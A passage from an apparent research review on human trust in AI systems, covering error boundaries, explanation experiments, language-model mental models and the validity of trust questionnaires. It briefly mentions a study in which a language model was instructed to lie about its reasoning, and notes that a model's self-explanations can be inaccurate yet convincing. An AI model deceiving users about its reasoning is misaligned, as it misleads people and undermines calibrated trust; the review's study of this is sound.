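| Trust summarises past experience | No change until she sees new cases | No change until she sees new cases |
| Trust stands in for understanding | She needs less trust | She needs less trust |

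The predictions differ most when users learn that a system is worse than they thought. If the doctor's trust rose after she learned this about the software, it would suggest that her trust score partly measured understanding. The robot that took the roundabout route seems to be such a case, but the ratings of its process, which include the items on understanding, hardly changed. The belief that the robot was capable explains the result better.

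Some of the accounts can be combined, since experience with a system may shape a user's mental model, which then shapes her expectations. The view that understanding is part of trust is harder to reconcile with Luhmann's view. A doctor who understood the software completely would get the highest possible score for understandability, but she would hardly be trusting it in Luhmann's sense. A questionnaire wouldn't reveal this if she took "I trust the software" to mean "I think the software is accurate."

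### Learning when a system fails

When a doctor is deciding whether to check a red box, the most useful part of their mental model is often knowing when the software fails. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues study how people learn this. They call the division between the cases a system gets right and wrong its *error boundary*.

Participants played an online game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, a participant who always accepted Marvin's answer would only break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The defects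 were random, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin went wrong.

One participant worked with a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that the colour made no difference.

People earned more when the error boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on one kind of object, such as red squares, rather than two. They also learned gradually when Marvin failed on most objects of one kind but never on anything else. But when Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent of those outside it, only about half the participants made the best choice, and practice hardly improved that share. Bansal and colleagues left out the worst-performing quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may have made learning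 look easier than it was.

An update can also make what people have learned about a system out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues raised the accuracy of an AI called Marvin from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through a game of 150 rounds. Players did better if the update only removed errors, for example if Marvin had failed on all blue squares and now failed only on small blue squares. If the update introduced new kinds of error, players did worse than those who kept the less accurate version, because they went on accepting answers that were no longer reliable.

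A nature reserve might use software to identify animals in photographs from its cameras. If the software is right on 95 per cent of daytime images and 60 per cent of night images, and 70 per cent of the images are taken in the daytime, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 84.5 per cent.

Two ecologists use the software. Aalto knows only that it is right 84.5 per cent of the time, while Berg knows its separate accuracy figures for day and night images. If a questionnaire asked how often the software is right, both would give the same correct answer, so their overall trust would be equally accurate. But suppose each has 1,000 images, has time to check 300, and spots every mistake in the images checked. The software makes 35 mistakes in the daytime images and 120 in the night images. Aalto has no reason to choose particular images, so he checks 300 at random and can expect to find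 about 46 mistakes. Berg checks the 300 night images and finds all 120. After they correct the mistakes they find, Aalto's results are about 89 per cent accurate and Berg's are 96.5 per cent accurate.

Berg's advantage depends on her identifying the animals better than the software can. If she couldn't tell a fox from a badger in the dark either, knowing about the problem with night images would give her a reason to be cautious but wouldn't let her correct the software's mistakes.

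Aalto might struggle to discover the pattern himself, because the software makes mistakes both by day and by night, and people in Bansal and colleagues' game hardly learned a boundary with errors on both sides. It may therefore be better to tell users about the pattern. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers find out how a system performs on different groups of cases and give users this information as *behaviour descriptions*. A note on Aalto's screen that the software is unreliable at night would give him most of Berg's advantage.

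Research on this has developed slowly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that still few studies have compared how different patterns of error affect people who work with AI.

### Trusting what one does not understand

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, object to what they call the theory of mental models, which they attribute to Hoffman and colleagues. As they present it, the theory holds that people will trust a system if they receive explanations of how it produces its output. They reply that people routinely trust automation they don't understand, and that the theory would require doctors to become software developers.

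One can answer that knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it fails. Berg doesn't need to understand neural networks to check the night images. Bansal and colleagues draw the same distinction. Hoffman and colleagues also include knowledge of failures in a mental model, and they suggest asking users, among other questions, whether they can imagine circumstances in which the software would give wrong answers.

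Dorsch and Moll anticipate this reply and extend their objection to error boundaries. They argue that people rely on a car to get them to work without knowing the technical conditions under which its engine would fail to start. If people can trust a car without knowing these conditions, then knowing them can't be necessary for trust.

This seems right about trust. Aalto trusts the software without knowing its error boundary, and Luhmann would expect people to trust most where they know least about what could go wrong. But it doesn't follow that Aalto's reliance on the software is as good as Berg's. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that a good mental model leads to *appropriate* trust, which may mean trusting a system less.

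The car is also a poor comparison for two reasons. Most drivers have a rough idea of when a car might not start, such as on a freezing morning with an old battery. They also know immediately when the engine fails, whereas an image the software has mislabelled looks much like one it has labelled correctly, so a user who doesn't know where to look may never find the mistake.

Dorsch and Moll's further objection is harder to answer. A system that reports its confidence can help people decide when to follow it, even if they have never learned its error boundary. Dorsch and Moll argue that a theory of error boundaries can't fully explain this, because Bansal and colleagues' definition covers only whether an answer is right or wrong. A doctor may also need to know when the software's confidence is misleading. Dorsch and Moll propose that AI systems should support decisions roughly as a colleague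 would, by giving reasons, confidence levels and examples of what would have changed the answer.

### Mental models of language models

Language models are harder to predict than software that only labels images. They can fail at tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at tasks people find hard. Researchers call this pattern a *jagged frontier*.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to an AI tool's errors on easy and hard tasks. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

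People who had seen more errors bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. This drop is small compared with the difference in value between a tool that succeeds nine times out of ten, which is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time, which is worth 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, though, so they may have been allowing for their own mistakes as well as the tool's.

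Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to lower participants' bids more than failures on hard ones, but average bids differed by only about a cent, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors as long as it is clear. A calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but this doesn't confuse people. However, the average bids don't show whether participants had learned the pattern. Someone who had learned it could bid high for diagrams the tool draws well and low for the others, and have the same average as someone who hadn't noticed it.

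With chatbots, a user's mental model may also include beliefs about whether the system has a mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) found that short videos could change how far people believed that language models have intentions or can remember things. In a follow-up study with 604 people, the videos also had some effect, though not a straightforward one, on how much participants relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The participants' beliefs changed because of what they heard about the technology, which is a problem for the view that trust only summarises a user's own experience.

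Users can also draw different lessons from the same experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Amon Rapp and colleagues on people who received nonsensical answers from ChatGPT. Those with a background in computing or a lot of practice treated the answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, and some found this frightening. After such an answer, an experienced user may think she should check the next one, while a novice may wonder about the chatbot's intentions.

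A wrong mental model can do more damage when the system acts on the user's behalf. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files by itself. Programmers often keep passwords in files they have told their version-control software to ignore. If this programmer assumes that the agent ignores those files too, she may unknowingly send her passwords to another company. She could make this mistake even if she were entirely right about the quality of the agent's code, because the mistake is about what information the agent has.

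*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should help users correct such misunderstandings. In conversation, the model would infer what the user already knows and choose its explanations accordingly. For instance, it could correct the programmer's mistake about the files. But a language model can describe itself inaccurately, and a false explanation may be especially convincing when it is fitted to what the user already believes. Researchers would therefore need to test whether users can predict the model's behavior better after talking to it, as well as whether they feel they understand it.

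## What explanation experiments show about understanding and trust

Experiments that give people explanations of an AI system usually test explainable AI's working hypothesis that explanations improve understanding, which in turn either raises trust or calibrates it to what the system deserves. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that many papers assumed explanations would build trust, but that the evidence on when they do was unclear.

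These two versions of the hypothesis lead to opposite predictions about a poor system. A doctor might learn from an explanation that her fracture software responds to a marker on the image instead of the bone. She should then trust the software more if understanding raises trust, but less if understanding calibrates trust.

### From explanation to better decisions

The hypothesis contains several causal claims, and each needs its own test:

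1. The explanation describes the model correctly. Researchers can check this without participants, for example by removing the words an explanation calls important and seeing whether the model's answer changes.
2. People understand the model better after they receive the explanation. This requires questions with right answers, such as what the model will output for a new case.
3. Better understanding changes their trust. A study has to measure the two separately and rule out other ways in which the explanation could have affected trust.
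4. Trust changes in the right direction. A study has to compare good systems with bad ones, or correct outputs with wrong ones.
5. People make better decisions as a result. A study has to record their decisions and score them.

An experiment that hands out explanations and only counts good decisions may find no improvement without showing where the chain broke.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's *faithfulness* (whether it reflects how the model works) from its *plausibility* (whether it makes sense to people) and its *utility* (whether it helps them reach their goals). A plausible but unfaithful explanation could increase people's trust while worsening their understanding.

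Prediction tasks are the most common test of understanding, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 participants to work out what fairly simple models would output, and how the output would change if the input changed slightly. People got fewer answers right as the models required more operations, so showing people how a model works doesn't guarantee that they can follow it.

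### Early experiments

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. To explain how a model classified a photograph, LIME makes many copies with different patches greyed out, records how the model classifies each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The patches with the most weight in the formula are the explanation.

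To see what people would learn from LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. They said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

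After the explanations, the number of students who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. This fits the idea that understanding calibrates trust, since the classifier did not deserve any. But understanding and distrust did not always go together. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five had some other reason for doubt. Afterwards, three still trusted it but only two did not mention snow, so at least one student trusted it even after spotting the problem.

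The experiment had no control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have made students suspicious. The students had all taken a machine learning course, so they probably knew why a classifier that relies on the background is unsafe.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Both definitions use the word "trust" to define trust. The students had to decide for themselves what the question about trust meant, and most may have taken it to be about accuracy on new photographs.

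Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested understanding more directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two or eight features of the apartment. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

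People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice this, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see it. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost eliminated this difference, which suggests that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment.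 People who saw the formula were also better at correcting the model's mistakes in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates first.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how closely people followed the model, but called this measure *deviation*, not trust. They also asked how confident people were that the model was right. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box. In a second experiment with lower prices, they found no significant difference in confidence.

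In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy defined trust by behaviour because earlier work suggested that people's reports of their trust poorly predicted their behaviour. Participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the AI's prediction and chose which answer to submit. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The main measure of trust was how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

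The comparison of explanations had three groups of nine people. One group saw only the AI's prediction, another also saw its confidence, and the third saw a bar chart of how much each fact about the person had contributed to the prediction. The chart made no clear difference to how often people switched, whatever the AI's confidence, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to make people wary when no bar stood out. People who saw confidence scores switched more often when the AI was confident, as calibration requires.

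With nine people in each group, only a large effect was likely to show up, so this is weak evidence that explanations fail to calibrate trust. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure people's mental models, so participants may have learned nothing from the chart, or learned something and not acted on it. The chart may have added little because everyone could already see how common high incomes were among people of the same age, occupation and so on.

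*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a far larger sample of 1,626 people. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for the answer to a logic question. Trust in this study meant accepting the AI's recommendation.

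On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone. People who also saw explanations of the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their losses when it was wrong offset their gains when it was right.

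The explanations for the logic questions cannot have taught anyone how the AI worked, because the AI did not produce them. One of the researchers wrote them, using a test preparation book for the correct answers and making up arguments for the wrong ones. The results on these questions therefore show that an argument can persuade people, but they do not show that understanding an AI makes people trust it too much.

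### Why explanations need not raise trust

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, argue against what they call the *Explainability-Trust hypothesis*, the claim that explainability is a suitable way to produce trust. They say an explanation might leave trust unchanged or lower it because the user already trusts the system as much as possible, because the explanation reveals a fault, or because the user can't understand the explanation or use it to judge the system.

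*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the best classifier and made no difference for the worst. Trust in the middle one fell when the explanation misrepresented how the classifier worked, but not when the explanation was accurate.

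Kästner and colleagues also cite less direct evidence. For example, they include a study in which explanations did not change how fair healthcare professionals found automated scheduling decisions. They count it as evidence about trust because, they argue, perceived justice usually goes with trust. A researcher who treats fairness and trust as separate attitudes would leave this study out.

Kästner and colleagues recommend that developers aim for trustworthiness before trust. They define a system as trustworthy to someone if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the missing justification. The detector would then be trustworthy to her even if she still refused to trust it.

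This gives explanations a role, but partly by definition. If trustworthiness belongs to the system alone, an explanation can only help the oncologist recognise that the detector is trustworthy, not make it more so. Kästner and colleagues say their claim is theoretical rather than empirical, and it still depends on people receiving accurate explanations they can use.

Defenders of explainable AI can accept most of this criticism and reply that they want trust and distrust to be warranted, that is, to depend on how good the system really is. Visser and colleagues note that an explanation can help people recognise a correct prediction or alert them to a wrong one, and that the Explainability-Trust hypothesis covers only the first use. On this view, the husky experiment succeeded because students lost trust in a bad classifier.

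The reply makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to confirm, because it is no longer enough to find that people trust a system more after reading an explanation. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews counts against the revised hypothesis, at least for explanations that highlight words, because people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Ferrario and Loi would also require that the explanation lead people to monitor the system less, but these experiments did not measure monitoring.

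### Recent studies with separate measures

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write explanations of the charts that explainable AI methods produce. Each of their 128 participants rated seven charts with and without these texts. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that they understood how the model behind each chart worked and that they trusted its prediction. The texts raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

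Truss and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in trust went along with the rise in understanding. The texts raised people's ratings of their understanding by 0.351 points on average, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust. The product, 0.239, is nearly all of the total 0.255-point rise in trust.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this result, though it looks like strong support for the hypothesis, does not establish cause, because they did not vary understanding independently of the texts. Anything that made people feel better about a chart could have raised their ratings of both understanding and trust. The language model was instructed to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and one text about a system that inspects circuit boards reported that its heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6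 to 96.3 per cent. That figure could have led a participant to trust the system more and, because she felt reassured, to rate her own understanding higher too.

The study also did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly. It shows that people who feel they understand a model also report trusting it, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Truss and colleagues did not compare good models with bad ones, so their results can't show whether trust became better calibrated.

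In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants' trust rose without a matching rise in how well they felt they understood the software. The software used Bayesian optimisation to suggest which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. Participants answered a trust questionnaire in a baseline phase and again with an explanation. Among those given rules as explanations, the total trust score rose from 56.4 to 59.9, but the average for understanding and predictability stayed at 3.2 out of 5.

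The same people's familiarity scores rose from 2.0 to 2.4, and their propensity-to-trust scores rose from 2.7 to 2.9. Propensity to trust is supposed to be a stable trait, so an explanation of one program should hardly affect it. Some of the rise in total trust may therefore come from practice or a generally warmer feeling about the software.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people reported less trust when the researchers had told a language model to lie about its reasoning. This result is encouraging, but participants only imagined being a reporter choosing a headline. The researchers concede that the task lacked the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

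Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so the two share about 4 per cent of their variation. The narrow 95 per cent confidence interval (0.17 to 0.22) applies only to the average, and individual studies could have found much stronger effects, or negative ones.

The average is also hard to interpret if the goal is calibration. If explanations expose a bad model in one experiment and show that a good model is sound in another, trust falls in the first and rises in the second. The results partly cancel out in the average, even though the explanations worked both times. Atf and Lewis also combined 60 studies that used surveys and questionnaires with 30 that used methods such as interviews and observation.

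### Definitions, tasks and participants

The main experiments differ both in what they measured as trust and in how they assessed understanding.

| Study | Measure of trust | Measure of understanding | Effect of explanations on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Whether people trusted the algorithm to work in the real world | Whether they mentioned snow | Fell, for a bad classifier |
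| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | None by that name; closeness to the model's prediction, and confidence in it | Guessing the model's predictions | No closer on ordinary cases; confidence rose in one experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Switching to the AI's answer | None | No detectable effect |
| Bansal and colleagues | Accepting the AI's answer | None | Rose, even when the AI was wrong |
| Truss and colleagues | Rating of trust in the prediction | Self-rating | Rose |
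| *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* | Questionnaire | Self-rating, within the trust questionnaire | Rose |

The best evidence that definitions matter comes from studies that measured trust in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often people switched to the AI's answer and how often their final answer matched the AI's, which other researchers had used as a measure of trust. The three groups differed significantly in how often they switched, but not in how often they agreed with the AI.

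Agreement rates change less than switching rates because they include cases in which the participant had already given the same answer as the AI. Suppose a participant and the AI give the same answer in 30 of 40 cases. If she switches to the AI's answer in 2 of the other 10, her switching rate is 20 per cent and her agreement rate is 80 per cent. If a confidence score leads her to switch in 6 of them, her switching rate triples to 60 per cent, but her agreement rate rises only to 90 per cent. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a small study finds an effect, even among researchers who define trust as behaviour.

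The trust people report can also differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, people using the classifier with medium accuracy reported about as much trust with an accurate explanation as with none, but their behaviour showed the most trust when they had the accurate explanation.

The effect of explanations can depend on the task, even when the definition of trust stays the same. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, when the AI was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, explaining its answer made participants less accurate than showing only its confidence. When it was wrong about a book review, the explanation made them about 5 per cent more accurate. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

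The effect of explanations on accuracy also depends on the gap in skill between people and the AI. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers and judge more accurately. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent, so accepting more of its answers helped even if people did so indiscriminately. The same rise in acceptance does little for accuracy when people are as good as the AI.

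Participants' experience may explain some of the remaining differences. In Truss and colleagues' study, people who rarely used explainable AI tools gained the most from the texts in both understanding and trust.

Studies disagree about whether explanations raise or lower trust, probably more because the systems differ in quality than because the definitions of trust differ. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment learned that a classifier was bad, and they would probably have been reluctant to act on its answers as well as saying they didn't trust it. Definitions seem to matter more when the system is reasonably good and the explanation has a small effect, because people can then rate their trust higher without acting any differently.

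This judgement is tentative because studies that use different definitions usually differ in other ways too. Ribeiro and colleagues showed highlighted photographs from a bad classifier to students who knew about machine learning. Truss and colleagues gave favourable texts about various models to people recruited online. Differences in the model, the explanation, the participants or the wording of the question could each account for the opposite results. It is also unclear whether Truss and colleagues' participants, who reported more trust, would have accepted more wrong predictions, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did.

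Studies are hard to compare even within one field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that range from whether people trusted an AI to grade injuries correctly to whether they trust AI at all, along with a behavioural measure that tracks trust over time. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) notes that explanations can also vary in density, tone and correctness.

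*Contextual Trust* (2023) argues that we can't take seriously the claim that explainability guarantees trust unless we know what trust is. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but it has less force against experiments with a stated measure. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighted words led people to accept more wrong answers about beer reviews, which is useful to know whether or not accepting an answer counts as trust.

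## What trust questionnaires measure

Several of the experiments on explanations measured trust by asking people to rate statements about an AI system. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) proposed the set of statements that AI researchers use far more than any other. It was proposed for automation, and later papers usually cite the journal version from 2000. People rate each of the 12 statements, or *items*, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items are favourable, including "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

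### From answers to a score

Some researchers calculate a single trust score. They reverse the answers to the unfavourable items by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 for "The system is deceptive" becomes a 2, and then average all 12 numbers. Others leave the answers as they are and calculate two averages, one for trust from the seven favourable items and one for distrust from the five unfavourable ones.

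Suppose three doctors fill in the questionnaire about their hospital's fracture software. Dahl has no strong opinion and answers 4 to every item. Eriksen has seen the software find fractures she had overlooked, but also miss obvious ones. She answers 5 to every favourable item and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 to the unfavourable ones. Friis started work this morning and is neither confident in the software nor suspicious of it, so she answers 1 to every item.

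Eriksen's unfavourable answers become 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 after reversal, which add up to 13. Her favourable answers add up to 35, so her combined score is 48 ÷ 12, or 4.0.

| | Combined score | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl (undecided) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Eriksen (has reasons for both) | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Friis (new to the software) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Dahl and Eriksen have the same combined score, although Eriksen has stronger views in both directions. Friis's 3.5 looks like mild doubt, but she has no opinion. Separate scores for trust and distrust distinguish the three doctors, but they are worth reporting only if trust and distrust are different attitudes.

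### Reliability, factor structure and validity

A questionnaire is *reliable* if its scores are consistent. The usual check is *Cronbach's alpha*, which rises with the number of items and with how closely the answers to them correlate. If the answers to all items vary equally, the formula is:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. A high alpha is a poor test of whether all the items measure one thing, though researchers often treat it as a sign that they do. Suppose the seven favourable items correlate with one another at .8, and so do the five unfavourable ones, but a favourable item and a reversed unfavourable one correlate at only .4. The items clearly form two groups, but the average correlation over all 66 pairs is .59, which gives an alpha of .94, a value most researchers would call excellent.

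*Factor structure* is the better guide to how many things a questionnaire measures. In a *confirmatory factor analysis*, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how closely this model reproduces the correlations in people's answers.

A questionnaire is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can only check this indirectly, for example by testing whether scores are higher for a good system than for a bad one, correlate with scores on similar questionnaires, and predict what people intend to do. These checks can expose a bad questionnaire, but passing them doesn't show that a questionnaire measures trust in particular, because one about how much people like a system would probably pass them all too.

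### Different questions under one name

Other trust questionnaires contain quite different items. The table compares Jian and colleagues' items with some from Madsen and Gregor's 25-item scale and with the statements that Choung and colleagues based on Mayer and colleagues' model. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduces Madsen and Gregor's scale.

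| Questionnaire | Sample items | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | "The system has integrity"; "I am familiar with the system" | The system's character; the user's experience of it |
| Madsen and Gregor | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions"; "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system" | Technical competence; emotional attachment |
| Choung and colleagues | Smart technologies care about our well-being; smart technologies work well | Benevolence; competence |

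These differences could change which of two products appears more trusted by its users. A doctor who has read good trials of a new tool may rate it as reliable on her first day using it, but she can't yet be familiar with or attached to it. Her colleague may be fond of a mediocre tool after three years of use. The new tool would probably score higher on Jian and colleagues' items and Choung's statements about competence, and the old one on Madsen and Gregor's items on attachment.

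Madsen and Gregor's attachment items resemble McAllister's measure of affect-based trust between colleagues. Both include a statement about feeling a loss, though in the attachment items only the user feels it. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, the emotional parts of Madsen and Gregor's scale are the strongest indicators of trust, but nobody has yet reported a full validation of the scale.

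Seven of the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire describe the system, for example as dependable or underhanded. They therefore measure perceived trustworthiness, as Choung's statements do. The other five describe the user's state, but none is about whether she is willing to depend on the system when she has something to lose.

The familiarity item is the oddest of the five. Rask, the radiologist who doubts her fracture tool and follows it only because she has to, might have used it every day for two years. If she answered 2 to the other six favourable items and 7 to this one, her familiarity with the tool would raise her trust score from 2.0 to 2.7, even though most of what she knows about it is bad.

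Some experiments on AI borrowed items from questionnaires on even less related subjects. One questionnaire in the supplement is Roobina Ohanian's, which she wrote for rating celebrities who endorse products. Its section on attractiveness includes the pair "sexy–not sexy", though other pairs, such as "reliable–unreliable", are sensible for AI.

### How ratings of words became twelve statements

Jian and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that came from data, because earlier ones had depended on their writers' theories of trust. They also wanted to test the assumption that distrust is the opposite of trust, and to find out whether trust in machines differs from trust between people. They proceeded in three stages:

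1. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics described what trust and distrust meant to them and judged whether 138 words had anything to do with trust. After dropping some words and adding others from the descriptions, the researchers had 96.
2. A further 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Each person considered only one of the two, and thought about either people, automated systems or trust in general.
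3. Thirty people compared 30 of the words in pairs, including "love" and "sneaky", and rated how similar they were. A *cluster analysis*, which sorts words into groups by similarity, then produced the groups on which the researchers based the 12 items.

In the third stage, for example, "cruel" and "harm" formed a group, and the questionnaire has an item about a "harmful or injurious outcome". "Familiarity" formed a group by itself. Some students had judged it unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. In the second stage it was one of the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems, along with "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability" and "honor".

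The words most closely related to trust were much the same for people and for machines, and the similarity ratings put the words in much the same order. This is evidence that people use the word "trust" in similar ways in both settings. It doesn't show that they trust a machine for the same reasons they trust a colleague, because nobody in the study rated an actual machine or colleague.

Jian and colleagues also treated trust and distrust as opposites because of the second stage's results. The more closely a word was related to trust, the less closely it was related to distrust, with correlations of −.95 or −.96. They concluded that any other factor could explain at most 10 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings (1 − .95²).

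But these correlations are between ratings of words, so they show only that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings. "Praise" and "criticism" also have opposite meanings, yet a film review can contain plenty of both. Researchers have to ask people about a particular system to find out whether a person can both trust and distrust it.

Turning the words into statements is another weak point. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment, found that the scale met only 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire. It notes that Jian and colleagues did not define trust and that it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements. Anyone who uses this scale with Lee and See's definition is therefore combining a questionnaire and a definition that were developed separately.

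### Testing the statements on AI

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of the 12 items with AI systems. The researchers preregistered their online experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They recruited 1,500 American adults and kept 1,485 after checks for careless answers.

Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down. The good chatbot said a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one said 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants rated the 12 items, with "the AI" in place of "the system", and answered questions about their mood, the risk in the scene and their trust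 in that particular situation.

The researchers compared a model in which all 12 items reflect one factor with a model that has separate factors for trust and distrust. The table shows three measures of how well each model fitted the answers. RMSEA measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related.

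| Measure | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model missed all three thresholds. The two-factor model met two but missed the RMSEA threshold by a wide margin, so it describes the answers better but not fully. Some of the remaining misfit may come from near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable", because people's answers to them probably overlap more than a shared trust factor would predict.

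Most of the favourable items loaded strongly on the trust factor, at .95 or .96 for confidence, dependability, reliability and "I can trust the AI". Familiarity was the exception at .49, so it shared only about a quarter of its variation with the factor. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items.

The trust and distrust scores both reflected how the systems behaved. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.3 and 4.8. The results for the cars were similar. But participants had nothing to lose in any of the videos, and they rated the risk in the good chatbot's video at only 8 out of 100. Vereschak and colleagues would probably say that the 4.6 measures confidence rather than trust.

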